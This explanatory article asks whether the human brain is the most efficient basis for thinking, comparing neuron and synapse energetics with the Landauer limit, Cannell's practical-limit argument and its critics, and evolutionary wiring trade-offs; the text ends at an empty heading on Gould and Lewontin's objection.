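# Is the human brain the most efficient possible basis for thinking, and do models of intelligence assume that it is?

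## What does it mean to call the brain the most efficient basis for thinking?

The efficiency of the human brain is how much thinking it does with the energy, time, space and experience that go into it. To call it the most efficient basis for thinking is to say that no other system, living or built, could do more with the same resources. Researchers in neuroscience, computer engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) all study the brain's efficiency. Engineers have borrowed ideas from the brain since they built the first artificial neural networks, and forecasters have used estimates of its computing power to guess when machines will match it. How much sense either practice makes depends partly on how good the brain's design is and partly on how a good design is defined.

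### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries the cell's own signal away. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the standard account of how a signal starts and travels. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep different amounts of charged atoms inside and outside, which creates a voltage. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in and the voltage jumps for a moment. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions where the axon's endings meet other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the voltage of the next cell.

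A synaptic event is one signal crossing one synapse, and it is the usual unit for counting the brain's operations. The signal's effect on the next cell depends on the synapse's weight, which changes with the past activity of the two cells. Most neuroscientists attribute much of learning to these changes. This account is simplified, because neurons also release chemicals that spread widely, some pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia may contribute too. A count of synaptic events may therefore be incomplete.

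The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, but that figure is reliable only as a rough magnitude. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues arrived at it in 2009 from four brains, all male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains are enough only to place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same technique on five female brains and got 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

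Other basic figures are just as imprecise. In *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) uses 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, a power of 20 watts and an average of 0.7 spikes per neuron per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic events per second. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a paper on recording the activity of whole brains, gives 15 watts and a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres. *Information Thermodynamics*, a review of the physics of information in nerve tissue, gives 10 to 20 watts.

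### Artificial neural networks and transformers

An artificial neural network is a computer program loosely based on this picture. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. The weights start out random and change during training. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) describes training on language, in which the program hides some words in a text, has the network predict them, and adjusts the weights until the predictions match the hidden words.

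A transformer is one way of arranging such a network. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and today's large language models, the programs that power chatbots, use it. It takes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer updates these lists by mixing in numbers from other tokens, calculating for each text how much each token should contribute to every other. Much of this arithmetic can happen at the same time, which suits chips that do many multiplications in parallel.

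Training an AI model and using it are separate phases, and each takes its own computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10 billion FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer) to classify a picture. Training it took about a billion times as many, so it would have to classify about a billion pictures before use had taken as much computation as training. Popular systems do reach that point. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates that 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning work is use. The computation used per question has also been growing, since many developers now let their models do more computation before they answer, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls widespread. Brains don't have separate phases for learning and use, so a person can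 learn something in the middle of a conversation and apply it in the next sentence.

The substrate is the physical material that does the computing, such as neurons or silicon. The architecture is how the parts are arranged and pass information. The same transformer can run on different kinds of chip, and evolution has wired neurons into circuits as different as a retina and a cerebellum. The two still interact, because the arrangement of the parts affects how much energy they use. The brain keeps most of its connections short and packs them into three dimensions, and *Making BREAD*, a review of biological strategies for AI, counts this among the ways the brain saves energy.

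### Efficient at what, and with what?

Efficiency is how much of a given result a system gets from a given resource. At least five resources matter when comparing brains and machines.

- Energy, in joules per task. A watt is one joule per second.
- Time, which can mean the wait for one answer (latency) or the number of answers per second (throughput). A machine that handles a hundred requests together in one second has a throughput of a hundred per second, but each user still waits the full second.
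- Volume, which matters a great deal to an animal that has to carry its brain about.
- Training data, the experience a system needs before it can do the task. Agoston reports that a child learns to speak from about 3,000 times fewer words than the 3 billion used in training one kind of language network. The ratio counts words only and leaves out everything the child sees and handles.
- Steps of computation, in synaptic events or FLOP.

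Even this list leaves out memory and the speed at which information moves. Carlsmith points out that both are part of computing power, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data.

Dehghani and colleagues show that these measures don't rise and fall together, even among closely related models. They compared the ordinary transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer uses the same weights at every layer, so it has few weights to store, but repeating the layers still takes arithmetic. The Switch Transformer stores a great many weights but sends each token through only a small part of them. For a given number of stored weights, the Universal Transformer does well on quality and the Switch Transformer does badly, but the order reverses for a given number of FLOP. A researcher who reports only one of these numbers can make either design look like the efficient one, perhaps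 without noticing.

A claim about efficiency must define the result as carefully as the resource, and the result of "thinking" is hard to define (formal measures of intelligence are a subject of their own). It is also hard to decide which energy use to count. During a conversation, the brain also regulates the body and processes sight and sound. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts of the brain's power toward the conversation, because a living brain cannot switch off these other functions. For learning, however, Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, because the body gathers the experience. Both choices are defensible, though the second figure is five times the first.

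### Two machines and a frontier

Which of two machines is more efficient can depend on how efficiency is measured. Suppose two machines answer the same exam questions equally well. One of them, Slow, takes ten seconds and 50 joules per question, and the other, Fast, takes one second and 400 joules. Slow answers eight times as many questions per joule, while Fast answers ten times as many per second. Someone who wants a single score, where lower is better, might multiply energy by time. Slow then scores 500 and Fast scores 400, so Fast wins. If energy is scarce, they might square the energy before multiplying, in which case Slow wins with 25,000 against 160,000.

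Constraints can determine the choice between Fast and Slow when scores do not. A battery that allows 100 joules per question rules out Fast, and a two-second deadline rules out Slow. So "optimal" is useful only with both a measure and a set of constraints, and it means the best available by that measure under those constraints.

A third machine takes twelve seconds and 60 joules. It is worse than Slow on both measures, so a buyer who cares about energy and time has no reason to choose it. Neither Slow nor Fast beats the other on both measures. They lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. A frontier usually contains many designs, and each may be the best choice for some buyers.

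Companies that run language models face this trade-off daily. To answer a request, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, which uses energy, but one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as (mb + k)/b, or m + k/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy used to fetch the weights, and m is the extra energy each request adds. As the batch grows, the energy per token falls towards m, quickly at first and then hardly at all, while the wait between tokens gets longer.

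Neuroscientists have begun to apply the same idea to living cells. Jedlicka, Bird and Cuntz (2022), in *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy*, describe a simulation of neurons that help to locate sounds by detecting signals that arrive together. The modellers varied the cell's properties and scored each version on how well it detected these coincidences and how much energy it used. A version fitted to measurements of real cells came out close to the frontier. This is decent evidence that evolution reduced this kind of cell's energy use without impairing its function. But the frontier consists of variations on one neuron, so we can't infer from it whether a device made of something else could beat them all. Jedlicka and colleagues also caution that a cell that misses the predicted frontier may be doing a third job that the analysis left out.

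### Three claims that run together

Someone who calls the brain the most efficient basis for thinking may mean any of three things. The physical claim is that neurons compute close to the limits set by physics. The design claim is that the brain's architecture and ways of learning are the best possible. The modelling claim is that the brain is the right model for a theory of intelligence.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, make a strong form of the physical claim. They estimate that the brain computes and communicates on only 1.26 times the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing information must give off, which they express as an efficiency of 79 per cent. The figure comes from their own simulated model of neurons arranged on spheres, and it depends on how much computing the model attributes to the brain, about 6 × 10^18 FLOP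 per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's performance at its tasks. The computing the brain does is a different quantity from the computing needed to match it, but a gap of several thousand times is a reason not to rely on the 79 per cent. Wang's (2026) commentary on the result, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, suggests that the brain may have almost reached its energy limit and, within a few lines, raises the prospect of better brain-inspired architectures. Such architectures may be promising, but a figure for the brain's energy efficiency does not establish that they are.

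A machine could use the least energy that physics allows at every step and still multiply 4,000 by 3,000 by adding up three thousand 4,000s. The physical claim would be true of this machine, but the design claim would be false, because long multiplication needs far fewer steps. A vacuum-tube computer that used long multiplication would have a good method but waste energy on each step. Carlsmith makes the same point about the brain when he notes that the most efficient ways of performing tasks "need not resemble the brain's ways". Inferring an efficient design from efficient neurons requires a further premise, for instance that evolution tested a wide range of possible architectures as well as reducing the energy each spike uses.

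The design claim also has a gap, because the best architecture depends on the substrate. Dehghani and colleagues discuss networks in which most weights are close to zero, so that a program can in principle skip them. Skipping them removes a great deal of arithmetic but saves much less time on current chips, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than multiplying them. In a brain, the synapse that stores a weight also applies it, so sparse connections seem much more worthwhile. An arrangement could therefore be optimal for neurons, under their constraints, and a poor choice for silicon.

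Neither claim, if true, would make the brain the right model. Birds may be hard to beat at distance flown per unit of food, but a theory of flight also has to cover aeroplanes, and Olin-Ammentorp observes that only aeroplanes carry hundreds of people across the Pacific. Even if the brain were the best thinking device physics permits, researchers could be slow to learn from it. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and alter in every detail. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not produce a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

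The modelling claim does not depend on the other two. A researcher can start from the human brain because it is the thinking system people have the most evidence about, while expecting both its materials and its wiring to be well short of the best possible. Geneticists likewise learned how heredity works largely from fruit flies, which they chose because flies breed fast and are cheap to keep.

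## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing?

The claim that neurons compute close to the limits of physics is the easiest of the three to test, because physics sets a minimum energy for one basic step of computing. Dividing the brain's power by the approximate number of steps it takes per second gives its energy per step, which can be compared with that minimum. Most of the disagreement is over what counts as a step.

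### The Landauer limit

A bit is a choice between two states, such as 0 and 1. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must give off heat. Suppose a machine resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain possible states by warming slightly.

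Erasing one bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, the Landauer limit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the limit at body temperature, 310 kelvin, as 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. At this limit, twenty watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

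Ordinary computer logic constantly erases information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so it's impossible to tell from a 0 alone which pair went in. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard many bits this way in each clock cycle, up to one per gate.

A computer could in principle avoid the limit by never erasing anything. For example, a gate with inputs a and b could output a unchanged, together with a 1 if a and b differ and a 0 if they match. Both inputs can be worked out from the two outputs, so the gate is reversible. A machine made of reversible gates could compute an answer, copy it into blank memory, and then run backwards to restore the rest of its memory to its starting state. Its circuits would also have to change state gradually, since abrupt switching wastes energy as heat. *Energy-Efficient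 Algorithms* cites proofs that any computation can be made reversible, but in the models those proofs use, the memory needed can grow as the square of the original amount or the running time can grow exponentially.

Brains don't work like this, because after every spike the cell has to use energy to pump charged atoms (ions) back across its membrane. The Landauer limit is therefore a fair standard for judging the efficiency of the brain as it is, although it isn't the minimum energy for every machine that might think.

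### The energy in one synaptic event

Dividing the brain's power by its number of synaptic events per second gives the energy per event. This calculation uses the previous section's figures of 20 watts and an average of 0.7 spikes per neuron per second.

| | With 10^14 synapses | With 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events per second | 7 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^14 |
| Energy per event | 3 × 10^-13 joules | 3 × 10^-14 joules |
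| Multiple of the Landauer limit | about 100 million | about 10 million |

Measurements of metabolism provide a check on these figures. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) divides the energy use of primate cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, by its density of synapses, which gives 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP per synapse per second. ATP supplies energy to most processes in a cell, and splitting one molecule releases roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules. At 0.7 events per second, that is about 2 to 3 × 10^-14 joules per event, close to the figures in the right-hand column.

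The calculation attributes all 20 watts to synaptic events, including the energy that only keeps cells alive. Counting only the energy used for signalling would make the result several times smaller, which hardly matters when the gap is a factor of ten million. A bigger uncertainty is how many bits one synaptic event should count as erasing. The table compares each event with the erasure of a single bit. If an event were equivalent to a thousand erasures, it would be a thousand times closer to the limit.

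The previous section's estimate that the brain computes on only 1.26 times the minimum possible power assumes a very large number of bit erasures. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) starts from 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second, assumes that each one erases 128 bits, and arrives at a minimum of 2.37 watts. It compares this with the roughly 3 watts that it assigns to computing and communication, leaving out the rest of the brain's power. Spread over the synaptic events in the table, those erasures come to between 1 million and 11 million bits per event. Measurements in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, suggest that a synapse's strength holds about 5 bits, and nothing known about synapses makes millions of erasures per signal plausible.

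David Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that he expected estimates of the brain's computation based on the Landauer limit to be much too high. A neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, and he thought this machinery was very far from the theoretical limits of efficiency.

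### Computation and communication in the cortex

A large gap is easier to interpret once we know which processes use the energy. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated how much ATP neurons use for computation and for communication. They defined computation narrowly, as combining incoming signals until the cell fires. Communication meant sending the result on, through spikes along the axon and the release of chemicals at its endings.

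Levy and Calvert put the cortex's energy use at 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, figures that also appear in their preprint *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*. The rest of the brain's familiar 20 watts includes heat lost while cells turn glucose into ATP, the upkeep of cells, and the energy used by parts of the brain outside the cortex. Even with communication excluded, they estimate that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times the lowest energy per bit that physics allows.

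Levy and Calvert argue that the cortex is efficient by a different measure, the number of bits a neuron computes per joule when the energy used for communication is included. Each spike uses a lot of energy, however much information went into it. A neuron that fired after only a few inputs would use that energy to send a poor estimate. Waiting for more inputs improves the estimate, but each one uses energy and improves it less than the one before. Their formula puts the best number of inputs per spike at about 2,000, close to the number they derived from data on real cortex.

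That match is good evidence that energy has influenced how many synapses a cortical neuron has. The ratio of 35 is less secure, because it depends on how a neuron's energy use is divided between computing and communicating. An earlier draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), had a ratio of about 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) divided it differently and assigned 99.998 per cent to communication, compared with about 97 per cent in the later audit. Under the 2014 definition, one aspect of the remaining computation came out near the best that physics allows. But an animal has to supply the energy for communication under any definition.

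Communication also uses a lot of energy in computer chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules) for adding two numbers and roughly 64,000 times as much for fetching them from memory. Jacob Cannell has argued that sending a signal has its own high minimum energy requirement. If he is right, the Landauer limit for one bit is the wrong standard for both brains and chips.

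### Cannell's practical limit

Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the brain uses far more energy than kT ln 2 per synaptic event, but he claims that no practical machine could do the same work with much less. In a summary written for Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he puts the brain near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers. He excludes exotic machines, such as fully reversible ones, because he thinks they would be too large, slow or sensitive to noise.

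Cannell's argument begins with reliability. Heat jostles the parts of any device, and a jolt can flip a bit if the energy barrier between its two states is low. The chance of an error is roughly e^(-E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier. At the Landauer limit this chance is one half, which makes the bit useless, so Cannell allows 5 to 50 times that energy for each elementary step. A reliable device needs a high barrier, but it doesn't have to lose all that energy as heat. A careful enough design could recover most of it, though neurons and ordinary chips don't.

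He next models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use the energy of one elementary step to pass a bit along. That takes about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre. He estimates that the brain has a billion metres of wiring (10^18 nanometres) carrying about 10 bits per second, and so needs about 1 watt for reliable signalling.

The synapses have a separate minimum power requirement. Cannell treats a synaptic event as multiplying an incoming signal by a stored weight, with the result represented by the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. That number varies at random by about its square root, so b bits of precision, or 2^b distinguishable levels, require about 2^(2b) particles. For 8 bits this is 65,536, which Cannell rounds to 100,000. Using the low end of his range for the energy of an elementary step, that many particles require about 10^-15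 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, the synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt. The wiring and synapses together need a watt or two, about a tenth of what the brain uses.

Heat limits how much smaller or faster a brain could be. A brain one tenth as wide would have a hundredth of the surface, so if it used the same power, a hundred times as much heat would have to pass through each square centimetre. Coolant pumped through it could carry some of that heat away, as blood already does. Running the same brain a thousand times faster, with the same energy per event, would take a thousand times the power. Cannell concludes that slow parts and a very large memory are a sensible way to use 10 watts.

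Most of the gap in the table comes from the assumption that synaptic events must be precise. By Cannell's figures, that precision means each event needs at least about half a million times the Landauer limit. Real events then use roughly 20 to 200 times that minimum energy, before any allowance for wiring.

### Ions, wires and electricity bills

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by the argument but could not assess it himself, so in 2023 he offered a prize for checking it. The contest drew more than a hundred technical comments.

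Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, couldn't see how a synapse could come within a factor of a thousand of the best possible efficiency. About 10,000 molecules carry one signal across the gap between cells, and the cells must then gather them up again. Thousands of ions flow in through the membrane and have to be pumped back out. Each of these steps is irreversible and uses energy.

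Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on a yes or no. He said it also stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, adjusts the weight during learning and amplifies the signal, and that it needs many particles to do this precisely. Yudkowsky answered that this did not explain why so many particles were necessary. Cannell then pointed to artificial networks, where weights seem to need about 8 bits during training so that many small and noisy adjustments can add up.

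Cannell's estimate depends heavily on the assumed 8 bits of precision. By his own formula, 5 bits, about what the hippocampal measurements suggest, would take 1,024 particles, 64 times fewer. Counting particles is also only one way to represent a number. A digital machine can store an 8-bit number in eight reliable switches, although Cannell estimates that multiplying two such numbers digitally takes about 10,000 switches and the wiring between them, which cancels the saving. His figure is therefore a reasonable guess for a synapse that works by counting ions, but it isn't a minimum for every device that could replace one.

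The dispute over wires produced clearer results. Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, argued in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the minimum energy needed to send a bit does not grow with distance. He gave the deliberately silly example of all the digital information on Earth, which travels round the sun every year using almost no energy. He also rejected the idea that a wire works like a row of tiles that copy a bit to one another. When the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so the wire never has separate bits to overwrite.

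Sending a bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules in practice, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), or about 200 million times the Landauer limit. Byrnes attributes this to chips using the same voltage for transistors and wires. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly half a million times more energy than they need to. He lists possible remedies, such as tiny voltage converters and mechanical switches, but doubts that they will reach commercial chips soon.

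A commenter called spxtr tested Cannell's limit against a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. When 1 watt goes in, 94 milliwatts come out and the other 906 turn into heat. The cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second, according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel. It therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre as heat, far less than Cannell's lower bound of about 10.

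Cannell replied to Byrnes that "fundamental" was a regrettable choice of word. He had meant that wires face a trade-off between size and energy when engineers pack very small devices together, and a coaxial cable is enormous compared with an axon. He also said that axons and copper wires on chips use similar amounts of energy per bit for their size, which he took as a sign that both are at the same limit. Byrnes thought the match was a coincidence, because his own calculation from transistor voltage predicts about the same losses in chips. The critics have the better case on this point, because they used formulas that engineers test every day, while Cannell's defence replaces a physical limit with a claim about what is practical at a given size.

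Byrnes also thought that energy was the wrong thing to argue about. If an AI system matched a person while using a thousand times the brain's power, or about 20 kilowatts, its electricity would still cost well below the minimum wage where he lives. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, for example, it would cost 2 dollars an hour. He expected a shortage of chips long before a shortage of electricity to run them. Cannell largely agreed, but said that energy matters a great deal for robots and would eventually limit the number of such AI systems. By his estimate, all the power the world produces would run about 250 million of them at 20 kilowatts each.

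### How the contest was judged

Gietelink Oldenziel judged the entries himself. He announced that he would not decide who was right, but would reward entries that engaged with Cannell's technical claims and moved the debate forward. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), he named four winners: Byrnes, spxtr, Ege Erdil and a commenter called DaemonicSigil. Each received 150 dollars from a fund to which Cannell had contributed. Gietelink Oldenziel called his assessment a layman's. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but after the contest he was much more sceptical of them and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

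The prizes are therefore weak evidence about the physics. The cable calculation is stronger evidence because anyone with the manufacturer's figures can repeat it. A commenter on the award post also objected that a synaptic event, unlike a FLOP, is not a defined piece of work. A machine that performs a million FLOPs per second returns a million sums or products, but nobody can say how much thinking a million synaptic events must produce. We therefore could not calculate the energy per thought even if we knew the exact energy per event.

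### Speed, noise and size

The brain is limited by signal speed as well as energy. Spikes travel at up to about 100 metres per second in the fastest axons, which have a fatty insulation called myelin. In thin axons without myelin, they often travel at around 1 metre per second. At that speed a signal takes 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain, a distance light covers in half a nanosecond.

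Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they use more energy and space. Signal speed in the cortex rises with the square root of an axon's diameter, according to *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, so doubling the diameter increases speed by only about 40 per cent. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that it also doubles the energy used. The extra space a thicker axon takes up pushes other cells further apart and lengthens the wiring between them.

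Thinner axons would save energy and space, but they would produce more false spikes. The membrane channels that produce a spike are so small that ordinary heat can open one by accident. In a wide axon this does no harm, because many channels have to open together to start a spike. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter has so few channels that one accidental opening can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would take more energy to operate.

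A larger brain has room for more neurons, but its signals have further to travel. They take over a hundred times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's. Longer connections need thicker axons to keep up their speed, and the wiring grows faster than the tissue that does the computing. Keeping the two halves of a larger brain as quickly and fully connected as before would take a bundle of axons so thick that it would force the halves apart and cancel the benefit. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size* suggests that large brains probably give up some computing power to limit their size and energy use. Energy use per neuron also rises slowly with brain size. By the exponents in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling*, a cortex a thousand times larger would use about 1.4 to 3.2 times as much energy per neuron. Laughlin expects diminishing returns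 from larger brains but doubts that there is a fixed maximum size.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information per second across a range of activities. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

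Dividing 20 watts by this rate gives 2 joules per bit of behaviour, nearly 10^21 times the Landauer limit. This ratio is a poor measure of the brain's efficiency because it counts only the bits of behaviour, not the computing needed to produce them. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then make a move worth about 5 bits. The brain also has to reduce large amounts of sensory data to the few facts that matter for the next action.

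The estimate is more useful as evidence about speed. In an earlier draft, Levy and Calvert put the information rate of a single cortical neuron at more than 7 bits per second, at least for short periods. A whole person therefore acts at about the information rate of one or two neurons. The physics of spikes alone can't explain such a low rate, and Zheng and Meister treat the cause as an open question. A brain made of the same neurons might think faster if it could work on several lines of thought at once.

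### The best possible with neurons

Several parts of the brain seem close to the best that living neurons can achieve, measured in information per joule. The thinnest axons are near the diameter below which noise would make their signals unreliable. The number of inputs to a cortical neuron is near Levy and Calvert's estimate of the most efficient number. Synapses provide a more direct test, because experimenters can change the strength of a signal and measure the effect. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes this test at a synapse that relays signals from the eye. Stronger signals there would carry more information, but currents larger or smaller than the natural ones carry less information per unit of energy.

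Energy is clearly scarce for the brain as a whole. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that if neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes per second, the brain would use more energy than it normally does. One would expect the parts of a brain with so little energy to spare to waste little of it.

The evidence concerns the brain's components, such as axons and synapses, and doesn't show that the human brain arranges them in the best possible way for thinking. Arrangements differ greatly between animals. Primates pack neurons much more densely than rodents do, and Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain of about 45 kilograms. The human brain also has to fit inside a body that can carry, feed and cool it. Byrnes imagined brains in vats of chilled liquid, which could grow far larger than ours without a skull to limit them. Nobody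 knows how to build one, but no law of physics rules it out. Whether evolution could have found a better arrangement is a separate question.

### The best possible with any matter

The brain is far from the physical limits of computing if a computer doesn't have to be made of neurons. A synaptic event uses ten million to a hundred million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Even if Cannell is right that a synapse needs 8 bits of precision and must get them by counting ions, that constraint applies only to synapses built that way. Signals in other materials travel about a million times faster than the fastest spikes, and coaxial cables already carry bits for less energy than his model allows. A reversible computer could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit.

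Cannell's narrower claim, that no practical machine with the brain's size and power consumption could do its work much better, is harder to dismiss. Nobody has built such a machine, and present AI hardware uses far more power than a brain. But the claim depends on three things that the physics of computation does not settle: estimates of synaptic precision, current ways of making switches, and the assumption that a competing machine would have to perform the same operations as the brain.

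Other biological processes can be much more energy-efficient than a neuron's spike. Wolpert gave Open Philanthropy the example of ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions and which he described as very energy-efficient. A ribosome works on molecules within its reach, whereas a neuron uses most of its energy to send signals along a leaky membrane over distances millions of times the width of a molecule.

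## Could evolution have found the best design for a brain?

Some axons and synapses carry nearly as much information per joule as living neurons can, and natural selection is the obvious explanation. An animal whose brain wastes energy has less left for growing, escaping and breeding, so relatives with more efficient brains leave more offspring. If selection could adjust the thickness of an axon, it may also have adjusted the arrangement of the whole brain, but this argument is weaker for the whole brain than for its parts, and some clever animals have brains with a very different layout from ours.

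### Three rules for saving energy

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and their lineages separated half a billion years ago. Yet both animals gather their neurons into clusters and their axons into cables, and both have special structures for storing patterns and producing movements. In *Why a Bigger Brain?*, a chapter of their book on neural design, Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin argue that these similarities can't be accidental. They think both brains were shaped by the same constraint, which is that sending information takes a lot of resources.

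The space and energy needed to send information rise faster than the amount of information sent. An axon that carries twice as many spikes per second is about twice as thick, so it has four times the volume and needs about four times the energy. Two thin axons can therefore carry as many spikes as one thick axon in half the space. They can also carry more information, because each spike carries less information when spikes come often. Sterling and Laughlin draw three rules from this: send only what is needed, send it at the lowest acceptable rate, and use as little wire as possible.

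The first rule resembles the older efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory neurons convey as much information as they can for the energy they use. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed an early version in 1961. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an eye that sent a separate signal for every point would send mostly redundant information. The eye can use fewer spikes by signalling mainly where the brightness changes.

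### A simulated patch of cortex

In *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of neurons designed only for efficient coding. It had 400 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, and 100 inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to. The network had to track three changing features of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. Its score combined the tracking error, weighted at 70 per cent, and the energy used in firing, weighted at 30 per cent. Apart from some random noise, a neuron fired only if its spike would improve the score.

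Koren and colleagues derived from this rule how the neurons should behave and connect, then searched for the best values of the remaining settings. The best ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons was 3.75 to 1, close to the 4 to 1 found in mouse cortex, and the best connection strengths were similar to measured ones. In the model, excitatory neurons that responded to similar features suppressed one another through the inhibitory neurons. This kept one neuron from repeating what another had sent. Experimenters have seen the same kind of competition in visual cortex after activating single neurons with light. When the modellers shuffled the connections, the network made larger errors and used more energy.

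These matches are good evidence that energy has helped to shape sensory cortex, but they depend partly on the 70 and 30 per cent weights, which the modellers chose and which change the best ratio of neurons. Human cortex reportedly has a ratio of about 2 to 1, which also fits the model because Koren and colleagues treat anything from about 2 to 1 up to 4 to 1 as compatible with efficient coding. A range that broad is easier to match than the single figure of 3.75 to 1 suggests.

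The most brain-like network was not quite the most efficient one either. In real brains, a neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, and the modellers included this restriction. A simpler network with only one type of neuron, each able to do both, scored slightly better than the excitatory part of the realistic one. But the simpler network was unstable. If the penalty for using energy was too low, its neurons fired at rates no living cell could reach. The division into two types may therefore be worth a small loss of efficiency. However, the model represents an early stage of sensory processing and tracks only three features, which is much simpler than thinking.

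### Short wires and direct wires

Larger brains show clear signs of economical wiring. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse, and if its brain had the same layout, its neurons could not be nearly as well connected as a mouse's. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how large mammals' brains compensate by grouping neurons that do similar work into densely connected modules, with few long connections between modules. The two halves also specialise, so less information has to cross between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards these features, which people once took for marks of intelligence, as "backbends" that a big brain must do to stay connected at all.

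However, the shortest wiring isn't the best for thinking. In 2014 Emiliano Santarnecchi and his colleagues used brain scans to measure how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between two others. People with more direct paths tended to have higher IQs. In 2009 Edward Bullmore's group had similarly found that, among 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication between areas had the best working memory. Bullmore concluded that, for intelligence, "you can't simply minimize wiring".

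Both results are correlations, and 29 people is a small sample, so they don't show that extra long-distance connections would make anyone cleverer. They do suggest that brains face a trade-off between keeping wiring short and connecting distant regions directly. An animal that gets by with less thinking may do better with shorter wiring, and its brain would be no less optimal for survival and reproduction.

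### Gould and Lewontin's objection

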